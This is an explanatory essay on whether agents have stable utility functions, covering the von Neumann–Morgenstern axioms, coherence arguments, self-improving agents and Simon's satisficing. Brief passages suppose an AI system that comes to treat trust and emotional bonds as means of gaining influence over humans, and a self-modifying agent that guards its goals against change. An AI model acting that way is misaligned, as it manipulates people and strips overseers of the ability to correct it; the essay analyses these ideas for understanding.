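# Expected Utility Maximisers and Bounded Agents: Do Real Decision Makers Have Stable Utility Functions?

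## What it means to have a utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred options get higher numbers, or higher expected numbers when outcomes are uncertain. An expected utility maximiser always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, according to a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. Economists use this model for consumers and investors, many philosophers treat it as a minimal account of rational choice, and some AI safety researchers expect sufficiently capable AI systems to fit it.

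In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four fairly modest-looking rules will choose exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether people, institutions or machines obey the rules, and about how much we would learn if they did.

### The axioms and the theorem

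The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery, in this sense, is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a sure thing counts as a lottery with one prize. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M if it is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)M for the gamble that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. The axioms, for any lotteries L, M and N, are these:

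1. Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is some probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in between.
4. Independence: for any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing both options with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

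All four axioms have critics. Completeness requires a rational person to be able to compare any two outcomes, but it isn't obvious that they must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Someone who neither ranks these outcomes nor is indifferent between them has a preference gap. Transitivity looks safer, since a person who violates it may end up paying for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with (a money pump). Continuity implies that a person who prefers ten dollars to nothing, and nothing to death, would accept some small probability of death in exchange for ten dollars. Most people think they wouldn't, but they will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence seems harmless in the abstract, yet many people violate it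 in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

A representation theorem is a proof that one can describe preferences obeying certain axioms as maximising expected utility. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, with a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that L ≽ M exactly when U(L) ≥ U(M), where

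U(L) = Σ p_i u(x_i)

and p_i is the probability of outcome x_i in lottery L.

To sketch the proof, take the best and worst outcomes, and suppose the agent isn't indifferent between them. By continuity, the agent finds every other outcome x exactly as good as some gamble between those two. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Now take a lottery that gives each prize x_i with probability p_i. By independence, swapping each prize for its matching gamble makes the lottery no better or worse to the agent. The result is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the overall chance of the best is Σ p_i u(x_i). (This step assumes that the agent cares only about the overall odds, not whether they come from one draw or several.) By independence again, the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by that sum.

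Suppose Ana prefers a week in the mountains to a week by the sea, and a week by the sea to a week at home. She is indifferent between the sea for sure and a lottery with a 70% chance of the mountains and a 30% chance of home. Let u(mountains) = 1 and u(home) = 0. Then u(sea) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Her indifference commits her to other choices. She will take the sea over an even gamble between the mountains and home, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. She will give up the sea for an 80% chance of the mountains with home otherwise, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. She will also prefer a 40% chance of the mountains with home otherwise, worth 0.4, to a coin toss between the sea and home, worth 0.35. If she takes the even gamble over the sea, she has broken an axiom or her preferences have changed.

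The choice of 1 for the mountains and 0 for home was arbitrary. If we replace u by au + b, with a positive, the expected utility of every lottery becomes aU(L) + b, because the probabilities add to 1, so the ranking stays the same. Had we put the mountains at 5 and home at 1, the sea would have come out at 3.8, and Ana would have made the same choices. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, differing only in their zero and the size of a degree. Other transformations can change the ranking of lotteries even if they keep the outcomes in order. Squaring Ana's utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the three holidays in the right order but makes the even gamble, at 0.5, better than the sea. So only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities carry information. For the same reason, we can't meaningfully compare Ana's 0.7 for the sea with her neighbour's 0.6, or add the two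 together, without some further assumption about how to compare people.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage considered preferences between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. He showed that if these preferences satisfy a richer set of axioms, they yield both a utility function and a unique probability function that represents the agent's beliefs.

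### From pleasure to preference

Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick understood utility as a measure of pleasure or happiness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Daniel Bernoulli had already linked utility to gambling in 1738. He argued that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper would be foolish to do so, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

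Late nineteenth-century economists built their theory of demand on this sort of thinking. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, pictures Robinson Crusoe weighing an extra minute of gathering bananas against an extra minute of spearing fish. In this theory, Crusoe's pleasure explains his choice. Shortly after the Second World War, economic theorists gave this up and asked only that preferences be complete and transitive, with further axioms for special settings such as risk. The utility function became a summary of those preferences. On this newer view, the sea has a utility of 0.7 for Ana because of what she would pick, so its utility can't explain why she picks it over the even gamble.

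Mandler thinks that with this change the theory lost its reason for assuming that people can compare any two options. If everything we want delivers more or less of one common benefit, we can compare options by asking which delivers more. Without that benefit, it is unclear why a person should be able to compare them all, and he finds no explanation in modern decision theory. Defining preference as choice makes completeness automatic, because people do choose, whatever the options, but this is too easy an answer. A person who can't decide between two careers and stays in her present job has made a choice, but it would be odd to infer that she judged the present job better.

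### Acting as if, having, and ought

The change in meaning made it ambiguous to say that an agent has a utility function. This can mean that the agent behaves as if it were maximising one, that it contains one and consults it, or that it ought to maximise one. These claims need different evidence, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

The theorem by itself shows only that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which is how Levine (2026) puts it in *Math for AI Safety*. A soap film settles into the shape with the least area its wire frame allows, without calculating any areas. An agent could likewise make all of a maximiser's choices out of habit, by instinct, or by following rules that someone else worked out.

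The claim that an agent contains a utility function is a claim about its internal workings. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have objected that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. The objection has some force because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility explains, the same agent can also be represented as failing to maximise expected utility and having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Even if we assume that the agent maximises expected utility, a choice may not reveal the beliefs and desires behind it. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think it unlikely and hate getting wet. More generally, Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the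 world. He also notes that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation, which no brain or computer has, so an agent that looked up the utility of every possible future would never act.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers mostly take utilities to be psychologically real, while economists mostly take them to be representations of preference. He prefers the psychological reading for describing how people choose, and sees a role for the economists' reading for advising them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the economists more broadly. She holds that even someone who wants to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should treat the preferences in the formal model as facts about choice. However, a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews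 sets out the worry that if utility merely measures preference, and preference is whatever choice reveals, then the theory can't identify what caused a choice, doesn't limit what the agent may do in a novel situation, and is of only limited use for prediction.

The claim that agents ought to maximise expected utility is a separate one. Experiments in which people break the axioms don't refute it, because people can fail to choose as they ought to. Even a proof that rational agents maximise expected utility would give us no reason to think that a particular person, company or machine does. That would take a further argument. The best-known attempt is the coherence argument, on which capable agents will maximise expected utility because any other agent can fall into a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better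 in none.

### Why any behaviour maximises something

Even the modest as-if claim may be empty. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He starts with any agent's policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of the world. He then defines a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximises U, and the same construction works for any policy.

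Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both are expected utility maximisers under this construction, though neither seems to want anything. The axioms don't rule out such agents, because most of them concern lotteries and here we see only what the agent did. We need only an ordering that ranks the history it chose above the ones it didn't, and one always exists.

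Whether someone's choices fit a utility function depends on what counts as an outcome. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, explored this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco appears to violate transitivity. But if outcomes are whole histories, she may simply like travelling in a circle enough to pay $150 for it, which is consistent with transitive preferences.

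Ngo found three difficulties with the obvious remedy, which is to count only snapshots of the world as outcomes, so that being in San Francisco is the same outcome before and after the trip. First, no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, so the traveller could have changed her mind at every stop. Second, snapshots leave out some sensible goals. If someone wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, no single snapshot can determine whether she succeeded, since by the end there may be no trace of who read it in the 400th year. Third, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the journey. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them enormously. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in the two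 definitions of coherence he had used, though he stood by his overall argument.

Decision theorists had already met a version of this problem. Almost any violation of the axioms disappears if we redescribe the options, for instance by counting "nothing" and "nothing, when I could have had a sure prize" as separate outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes two responses. One is to limit the redescribing, either by requiring that the description of an agent's preferences balance fit against simplicity, or by ruling out differences between outcomes that no reasonable agent could care about. The other is to accept that the theory excludes nothing and use it to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. The second response is defensible, but the theory then makes no claim about what the agent will do.

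Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's argument as technically sound but held that it misses an important connection between obeying the axioms and pursuing goals. One plausible connection is brevity. Shah's function U only restates the agent's policy, with a 1 beside each thing the agent does. By contrast, a chess program's preference for winning over drawing and drawing over losing takes one line to write down, and it accounts for moves in positions that nobody has seen before. Shah expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function has to be fairly simple to be represented explicitly.

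### Predicting the next choice

So the claim that an agent has a utility function has content only if we specify the outcomes before we look at the choices, and require the function that fits some choices to fit others too, at later times, in other settings and under other wordings of the same options. A utility function that meets this requirement is stable. Ana has a stable utility function for holidays if the 0.7 we measured in January predicts what she does in June, when a travel agent describes the same gamble as a 30% risk of losing her trip.

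Neither condition restricts us to snapshots. The author with the thousand-year ambition can meet both, provided we state her goal in advance. We can then predict that she will pay for acid-free paper and won't be satisfied with forged library records. Shah's twitching robot fails because we can already predict its behaviour from knowing that it twitches, and the utility function adds nothing. A utility function is useful only where it predicts better than some plainer account of the agent, such as a habit or a rule.

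An agent's behaviour can change while its utility function stays stable. If Ana hears that the beach has flooded and stays home, her beliefs have changed, but her utilities may not have. An occasional slip is also only weak evidence of instability. Stronger evidence would be that we had to revise the function after each new choice, or that it shifted with details Ana herself would call irrelevant. Stability is therefore a matter of degree. An agent's choices may be predictable about money but much less so about its career, or consistent over a week but very different after ten years.

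Real agents may lack a stable utility function for several reasons. A bounded agent has limited time, information and computation, and may answer the same question differently when it has longer to think. An agent may also contain subagents, which are parts with their own goals and beliefs that compete or cooperate with each other. A utility function that fits the agent's choices today may then describe only the subagent in control at the time. Whether an agent has a stable utility function matters most for a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own rule. If that agency had the wrong utility function and kept it, nobody outside could correct it.

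## The case that capable agents become utility maximisers

Most people who expect capable agents to become expected utility maximisers accept that existing agents fall well short of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known holder of this view, says in the Stanford talk transcribed as MIRI's *AI Alignment* that humans are "wildly inconsistent" and don't really have utility functions. He claims that inconsistency leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, so an agent that is very good at getting what it wants will have eliminated most of its inconsistencies.

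### Paying to go in circles

Suppose Ben prefers holiday A to holiday B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 to swap any of them for one he prefers. He holds a ticket for A. A travel agent offers to swap it for C for $1, and he accepts. He then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. He now holds the ticket he began with and is $3 poorer. If his preferences stay the same, repeating these three swaps a hundred times will cost him $300.

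No utility function fits Ben's preferences, because one would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself. He has also followed a dominated strategy, since he could have refused every swap and kept both the ticket and the $3.

Yudkowsky tells the same story about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He points out that the argument doesn't determine which topping anyone should like best, since any ranking without a cycle would prevent the loss. The argument also doesn't depend on a swindler. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller will drive around in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving his position by his own standards.

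### Putting a price on a life

Few people have preferences that are so obviously circular. A more common kind of inconsistency is spread over many decisions, each reasonable-looking by itself. Suppose a hospital pays $10m to save one patient and refuses to pay $1m to save another. If it had paid for the second patient instead, it would have saved the same number of lives and had $9m left over. If nine more patients had each needed $1m, it could have saved ten people instead of one.

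Many people dislike even thinking about such comparisons. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from 2000 in which subjects read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1m on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most subjects got angry with Robert for considering the question at all. But other hospital needs can also save lives. In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has $100m and many options, including a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that saves a hundred. The machine costs about $33,000 per life saved and the training costs $100, compared with $1m for the transplant.

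Suppose Robert cares only about the number of lives he saves and has spent his budget so that no other allocation would save more. Then he can't have paid $600,000 per life for one option while refusing another at $400,000, because moving the money would have saved more people. So every option he funded costs no more per life than any he refused. We can therefore pick a price X between the two groups, and Robert acts as if a life were worth $X to him.

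This result holds only for options that are small compared with the budget, because an option can't be bought in part. A programme that saves 100,000 people for $200m costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it.

The price reflects how else the money could be used to save lives, not what a life is worth in some deeper sense. In a dialogue in *The value of a life*, Bob protests that a thousand viewings of a film can't be worth as much as a person, and Alice answers that anyone who wants to save as many people as possible with limited money must still put a price on life. Robert, by assumption, values a dollar only because it could save someone else. He also needn't have a figure in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

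Robert might not value all lives equally, and might let five seventy-year-olds die to save one ten-year-old. Yudkowsky allows this, but the exchange rate has to stay the same across decisions. If Robert gives up eight old people to save two children in one ward, and gives up two children to save four old people in another, the two decisions together lose four old people and save no additional children.

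The same reasoning applies to anything an agent wants and can trade. If someone always treats an orange as worth two apples and a plum as worth half an apple, then scoring an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5 gives her a utility function. The rates may depend on how much she already has, since a tenth orange may please her less than the first. But if no set of scores fits her trades, she could have traded differently and ended up with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

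### Adding uncertainty

To get to expected utility, the argument also has to show that a sensible agent weights uncertain outcomes by something that behaves like a probability. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. If she is offered 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands, in exchange for one apple, she values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. She accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. If her weights added up to only 0.9, she would value 1.1 apples whichever way the coin lands at 0.99 apples, and would refuse to trade one apple for them.

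Independence is harder to defend, because so many people violate it when faced with Allais's choices. In Yudkowsky's adaptation, most people prefer $1m for certain to a 90% chance of $5m, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5m to a 50% chance of $1m. Let u($0) = 0 and u($5m) = 1. The first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9. The second requires 0.45 > 0.5 × u($1m), which means u($1m) < 0.9, so no utility function satisfies both.

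These preferences can lose a player money, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a coin toss in front of it. Suppose a switch is set to the certain $1m, and in a minute someone will toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails she gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss she is choosing between a 50% chance of $1m and a 45% chance of $5m, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5m gamble. If the coin lands tails, she is choosing between $1m for certain and a 90% chance of $5m, so she pays another penny to move it back. She would have done better to leave the switch alone, whichever way the coin fell. This only works on someone who doesn't foresee the second payment, a limitation critics have emphasised.

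*On expected utility, part 2* uses a similar chain of trades to defend a gamble that many people would reject. Suppose you would rather take a coin toss that saves five people on heads than save one for certain, and would rather take a toss that saves fifteen on heads than save five for certain. Then you will pay a dollar to swap the one certain life for the first toss and, if it comes up heads, another dollar to swap the five lives for the second. Together, these trades give you a 25% chance of saving fifteen people and a 75% chance of saving nobody. If that sounds reckless when described all at once, you have to explain which step was the mistake.

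Yudkowsky calls these examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. For the theorem he defers to harder results, especially Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In his summary, any rule for acting on observations is either equivalent to starting with some probabilities and updating them by Bayes' rule, or strictly worse than a rule that is. He is most impressed that many theorems with different starting points lead to the same structure, and he thinks no rival to expected utility has nearly as much support. Critics reply that an agent with preference gaps can also avoid sure losses.

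### Why an agent would repair itself

Even if inconsistency harms an agent, the agent won't necessarily get rid of it, since people often keep harmful habits. Omohundro (2007) proposed self-improvement as a mechanism for removing it. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, he claimed that systems able to improve themselves will converge on the kind of decision-making that von Neumann's work describes. His later talk sets out the reasoning.

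He starts with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Once it is capable enough, those actions include changing its own software. A more efficient algorithm would help with every later decision, so the system has a strong reason to look for one. But a careless edit that altered its goals would harm every later decision, so the system also has reason to study how it works and state its goals clearly before editing anything. If it has several goals, it needs a way to weigh them. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide how much of one to give up for the other, and a utility function specifies that trade-off.

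Omohundro compares this with external pressures. Competitors in a market look for each other's irrationalities and profit from them, and rival species do much the same in nature, so both pressures tend to make agents more rational. But they act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can inspect itself can also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro thinks that, in the limit, such a system would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

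The theorems don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, as Ngo pointed out, but Omohundro thinks a capable agent would choose to. It would judge any proposed change by its current utility function, and by that standard switching to a different one would almost always lead to worse results. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone killed and so refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people.

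Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent might have an unusual utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for overwriting that function with the value zero. It might delete parts of a very large utility function that it never expects to need, to save memory. Or it might adopt a taste for revenge and advertise it to deter others from harming it, a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. The last is the most realistic, since people and states both benefit from a reputation for retaliating even when the retaliation itself gains them nothing.

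*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become a maximiser, and notes that Omohundro accepts that real agents can be only approximately rational. This is correct, but Omohundro (2008) didn't claim that the outcome was inevitable. He used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A more serious limitation is that repairing an inconsistency may take more resources than it would save, in which case an agent that reasons well will leave it alone. The argument therefore gives reason to expect self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies that cause large losses, but much less reason to expect them to remove those that cause small ones.

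### Which way would an incoherent agent reform?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has asked whether an incoherent agent has any more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. Ben liked every swap enough to pay for it, so from his point of view he spent $3 on three improvements. We think he should change because he lost $3, but it is unclear why he should count the loss and ignore the improvements.

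Grace thinks an inconsistency in one preference spreads to others. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. By swapping back and forth, they can turn $1 into $2, or $2 into $1, without making a trade they mind. If they also think a loaf of bread is worth $2, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. With enough of these comparisons, they are implicitly indifferent between almost any two things. They can then conclude just as easily that it would be better to become less coherent as more coherent.

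Grace doesn't think people are like this. Slightly inconsistent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and she has the impression that people become more coherent over time. She wants an explanation of why, one that would also apply to minds very unlike ours. One possible explanation is that Ben can compare whole courses of action. If we ask him whether he would rather have ticket A and $100 or ticket A and $97, he will presumably choose the $100, and he can use that preference to criticise his other three preferences. This seems right for most people, but it relies on Ben giving his view of the whole sequence more weight than his view of each step, and the money pump doesn't show that he must.

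Grace's challenge also leaves open which preference Ben should give up. Reversing any one of the three would protect his money equally well, but each reversal gives him a different favourite holiday. His favourite becomes B if he reverses his preference between A and B, C if he reverses B and C, and A if he reverses C and A.

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* suggests one way to choose. It describes a process in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Beliefs can change similarly, as when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example for values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they conflict.

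Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity, which means having a few general values, and what he calls conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals one already has. Utilitarians put so much weight on simplicity that they accept conclusions most people find repugnant. Someone who turns separate worries about pollution and vanishing species into a general concern for the environment gives up much less of what they already valued. Ngo expects both simplicity and conservatism to affect AI systems as well. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and because training changes them in small steps, their values should change slowly by default. A system that values being trusted and forming emotional connections with people might come to see both as ways of gaining influence over humans, which can make it more coherent but also much more dangerous.

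A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent would go along with this. If you care about X, Y and Z and notice that a single value W would generate all three, W may be a useful shortcut, but you still care about X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone with rules against lying and causing harm may have no way to decide when the rules conflict, and may not even know what counts as a lie. A more general value can settle such questions, but it may change the rules in the process.

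If Ngo is right, an agent's values can change as they become more coherent. His example is a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its consequences, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Her values now fit together better, but a utility function fitted to her earlier choices would predict her later ones badly. Omohundro's agent guards its values, which makes sense only once those values are definite enough to guard. Ngo calls his account very speculative. He notes that people feel little urge to systematise their taste in food, that AI systems may systematise less than humans do, and that the process can also run in the other direction, as when someone who wants a successful career gradually comes to care only about one particular ambition.

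### The economists' case

Economists use the model for a different reason. They think it predicts what people do. Milton Friedman gave the classic defence in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, where he argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the relevant mathematics, although he may know none of it. Similarly, if we assume that leaves grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, we correctly predict that they will be denser on the sunny side of a tree.

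Friedman also explained why firms should look like maximisers. A firm that strays too far from maximising its returns will tend to lose money and close, whether its managers decide by calculation, habit or luck. This partially answers Grace, because selection can remove incoherent agents without giving any of them a reason to change. If the economist specifies in advance that the firm is maximising its returns, the argument also avoids the problem that any behaviour can be described as maximising something.

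In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker applied this discipline to tastes. Because a change in tastes can explain any change in behaviour after the fact, they proposed to treat tastes as fixed over time and much the same for everyone, and to look for the explanation in prices, incomes and knowledge. For example, someone may listen to more and more classical music as she gets older. In their account, her desire for musical enjoyment stays the same, and she produces that enjoyment from her time and her understanding of music. Each hour of listening adds to her understanding, so enjoyment takes less time to produce and she chooses more of it.

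This would reconcile many apparent counterexamples with stable utility functions, but only if we can measure what replaces the change in taste. Years of listening or music lessons are suitable measures. If we infer her understanding of music from the fact that she listens more, we have only renamed the change in taste.

In an exchange about advanced AI, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how widely expected utility theory applies. Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains in an environment without rockets, yet people managed to plan a route to the Moon. He thinks this was possible because the coherence in human thinking is a simple pattern, and simple patterns carry over to unfamiliar situations. Ngo thought that our ability to pursue goals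 in a new environment depends on either its similarity to the old one or our capacity to reflect on our goals. The Moon landings show that people can pursue a distant goal with great consistency, but an engineer who does this at work can still have circular preferences about holidays.

### What the position predicts

If this case is right, inconsistencies should become rarer as agents become more capable, as the stakes rise, and as agents gain experience with a given kind of choice. A capable agent can notice conflicts among its choices that a weaker one would miss. Higher stakes make it worth thinking for longer. Yudkowsky accepts that following your instincts may be the best policy when buying a stuffed toy, but not when millions of dollars or human lives depend on the decision. Experience helps because someone who has lost money to a bad pattern of trades has had a chance to notice the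 pattern.

The prediction is that agents become more consistent as they become more capable, but not perfectly consistent, since that would take more computation than any real agent has. Yudkowsky adds that a machine much more intelligent than us might still have inconsistencies that we can't detect, in which case we should treat it as coherent. That may be good advice, but it makes the prediction harder to test on such a machine than on agents whose mistakes we can see. Bond traders should be more consistent about bonds than tourists are about holidays, and the same person should be more consistent about her mortgage than about her lunch. It would count against the position if experienced traders with their own money at risk were as easy to exploit with money pumps as beginners, or if more capable language models contradicted themselves as often as weaker ones.

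## The case that limits on thinking shape what agents do

Defenders of the coherence argument accept that no real agent has enough computation to be perfectly consistent, but they treat this as a small correction to the model. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, thought it called for a different model. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he noted that the standard theory requires a decision maker to value every possible outcome, know how likely each one is, and rank them all consistently. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this in choices of any complexity, and asked how an agent would choose if it had only the information and computing power that real organisms have.

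### Good enough

Simon proposed that agents sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the boundary set at the agent's aspiration level. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable, turn down every offer below that, and take the first that reaches it. Satisficing means searching until an option meets the aspiration level, then stopping.

One objection is that the seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replied that she may never have to compare them, because offers often come one at a time and she has to answer each before she sees the next.

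Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can go about 10^24 ways. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations for each of two test positions. A player who searches this way stops at a good move without checking whether there is a better one.

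Simon suggested that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find. An agent that keeps failing can also look for options it hadn't considered, and a persistent agent will search more before it lowers its standards.

An agent can also have several aspiration levels at once. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have a minimum for each and no rate at which she would trade one for another. If two jobs meet all three minimums, she takes the one she finds first, and a slightly higher salary for the other wouldn't have changed her choice. She has a preference gap between the two jobs, so her choice depends on the order in which she finds them, and no utility function defined over jobs alone will predict it.

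In 1956 Simon published a companion paper on how little an animal needs to survive. His autobiography, which Collins quotes in *Simon's Models of My Life*, describes an organism searching a maze in which it must meet "several incommensurable needs". Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, the animal sees 1,000 new places with each move, and it can go 100 moves without eating. The chance that it sees no food in that time is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. It can survive by wandering at random until it sees food, without ranking one meal above another. If water is about as common, it can look for whichever it needs more urgently and never has to decide how much water a meal is worth.

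### When a satisficer is a maximiser

In some cases, satisficing is the best way to maximise expected utility. Suppose Ana is selling her house. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each costs her 0.02 in time and advertising. If she already has an offer of r, her expected gain from another, before that cost, is the average of x − r over all possible offers x, counting offers below r as zero. This comes to (1 − r)²/2. She should keep looking while this is more than 0.02. Setting (1 − r)²/2 = 0.02 gives r = 0.8, so her best policy is to accept the first offer above 0.8.

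Other aspiration levels leave her with less on average:

| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average price | Search cost | Price minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

An observer who ignored the cost of searching might see Ana accept 0.82 and conclude that she wasn't maximising anything. Once we count the cost, she is an expected utility maximiser who cares only about money. The model also predicts that if each look cost 0.08, she would lower her aspiration level to 0.6. As with Stigler and Becker's account of tastes, this explanation is testable only if we measure the cost separately. Otherwise, if she had settled for 0.5, we could have said that each look must cost her 0.125.

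In *Satisficing*, the economist Roy Radner notes the general result that an aspiration level is the best rule when the searcher knows the distribution of offers, the offers are independent, and each look costs the same. But he adds that in some fairly simple and plausible search problems, no such rule is best. Ana and Simon's seller also respond differently to bad luck. Since Ana knows the distribution, she learns nothing about the next offer from ten poor ones in a row and should still hold out for 0.8. Simon's seller would have lowered her price by then, which can be sensible if she doesn't know the distribution, because poor offers are then evidence that the market is weak.

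### Thinking about how much to think

Ana's rule is optimal only if we ignore the work of finding it. She needed to know the distribution of offers and solve an equation, which takes time she could have spent on something else. Deciding how much time to spend on the equation is a harder problem than the original one, and it takes time too, so she would then have to decide how much time to spend on that, and so on. Simon's seller has the same difficulty. In an appendix, Simon derived her best acceptance price for each day, which equals what she can expect to get by waiting, and then pointed out that she would need almost complete information about future offers to calculate it. Radner concludes that at some level it stops being useful to assume that an agent searches for improvements optimally.

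In Ana's case the regress does little harm. If she guesses 0.7 and stops there, she loses less than 0.02 on average, which is less than the cost of one look. Rough answers are often nearly as good as exact ones, but not always, and an agent may have to think about a problem to tell whether a rough answer is good enough.

Another reply is that the agent doesn't have to do the calculation. The lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* point out that the theory specifies which acts to choose, not how to arrive at them. If you must turn left or right and calculating would itself lower your utility, then immediately turning in the better direction has a higher expected utility than calculating first. You may not know which direction is better, but habits and rules of thumb often lead to the right act without a calculation. For example, a fielder who moves so that the angle at which he sees the ball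 stays within a certain range will end up where it lands without having worked out its path.

This reply needs some process that gives agents good habits, such as evolution or learning. Simon thought evolution itself satisfices. In the passage Collins quotes, Simon says the theory of natural selection predicts only that survivors will be fitter than their losing competitors, a much weaker claim than that they will be as fit as possible.

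Some limits on thinking are quite different from search costs. *Bounded Rationality* imagines someone offering you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already accept. An ideal expected utility maximiser would win the money, but you probably wouldn't. Ana lacked information about future offers, whereas here you have all the information you need but can't process it in time.

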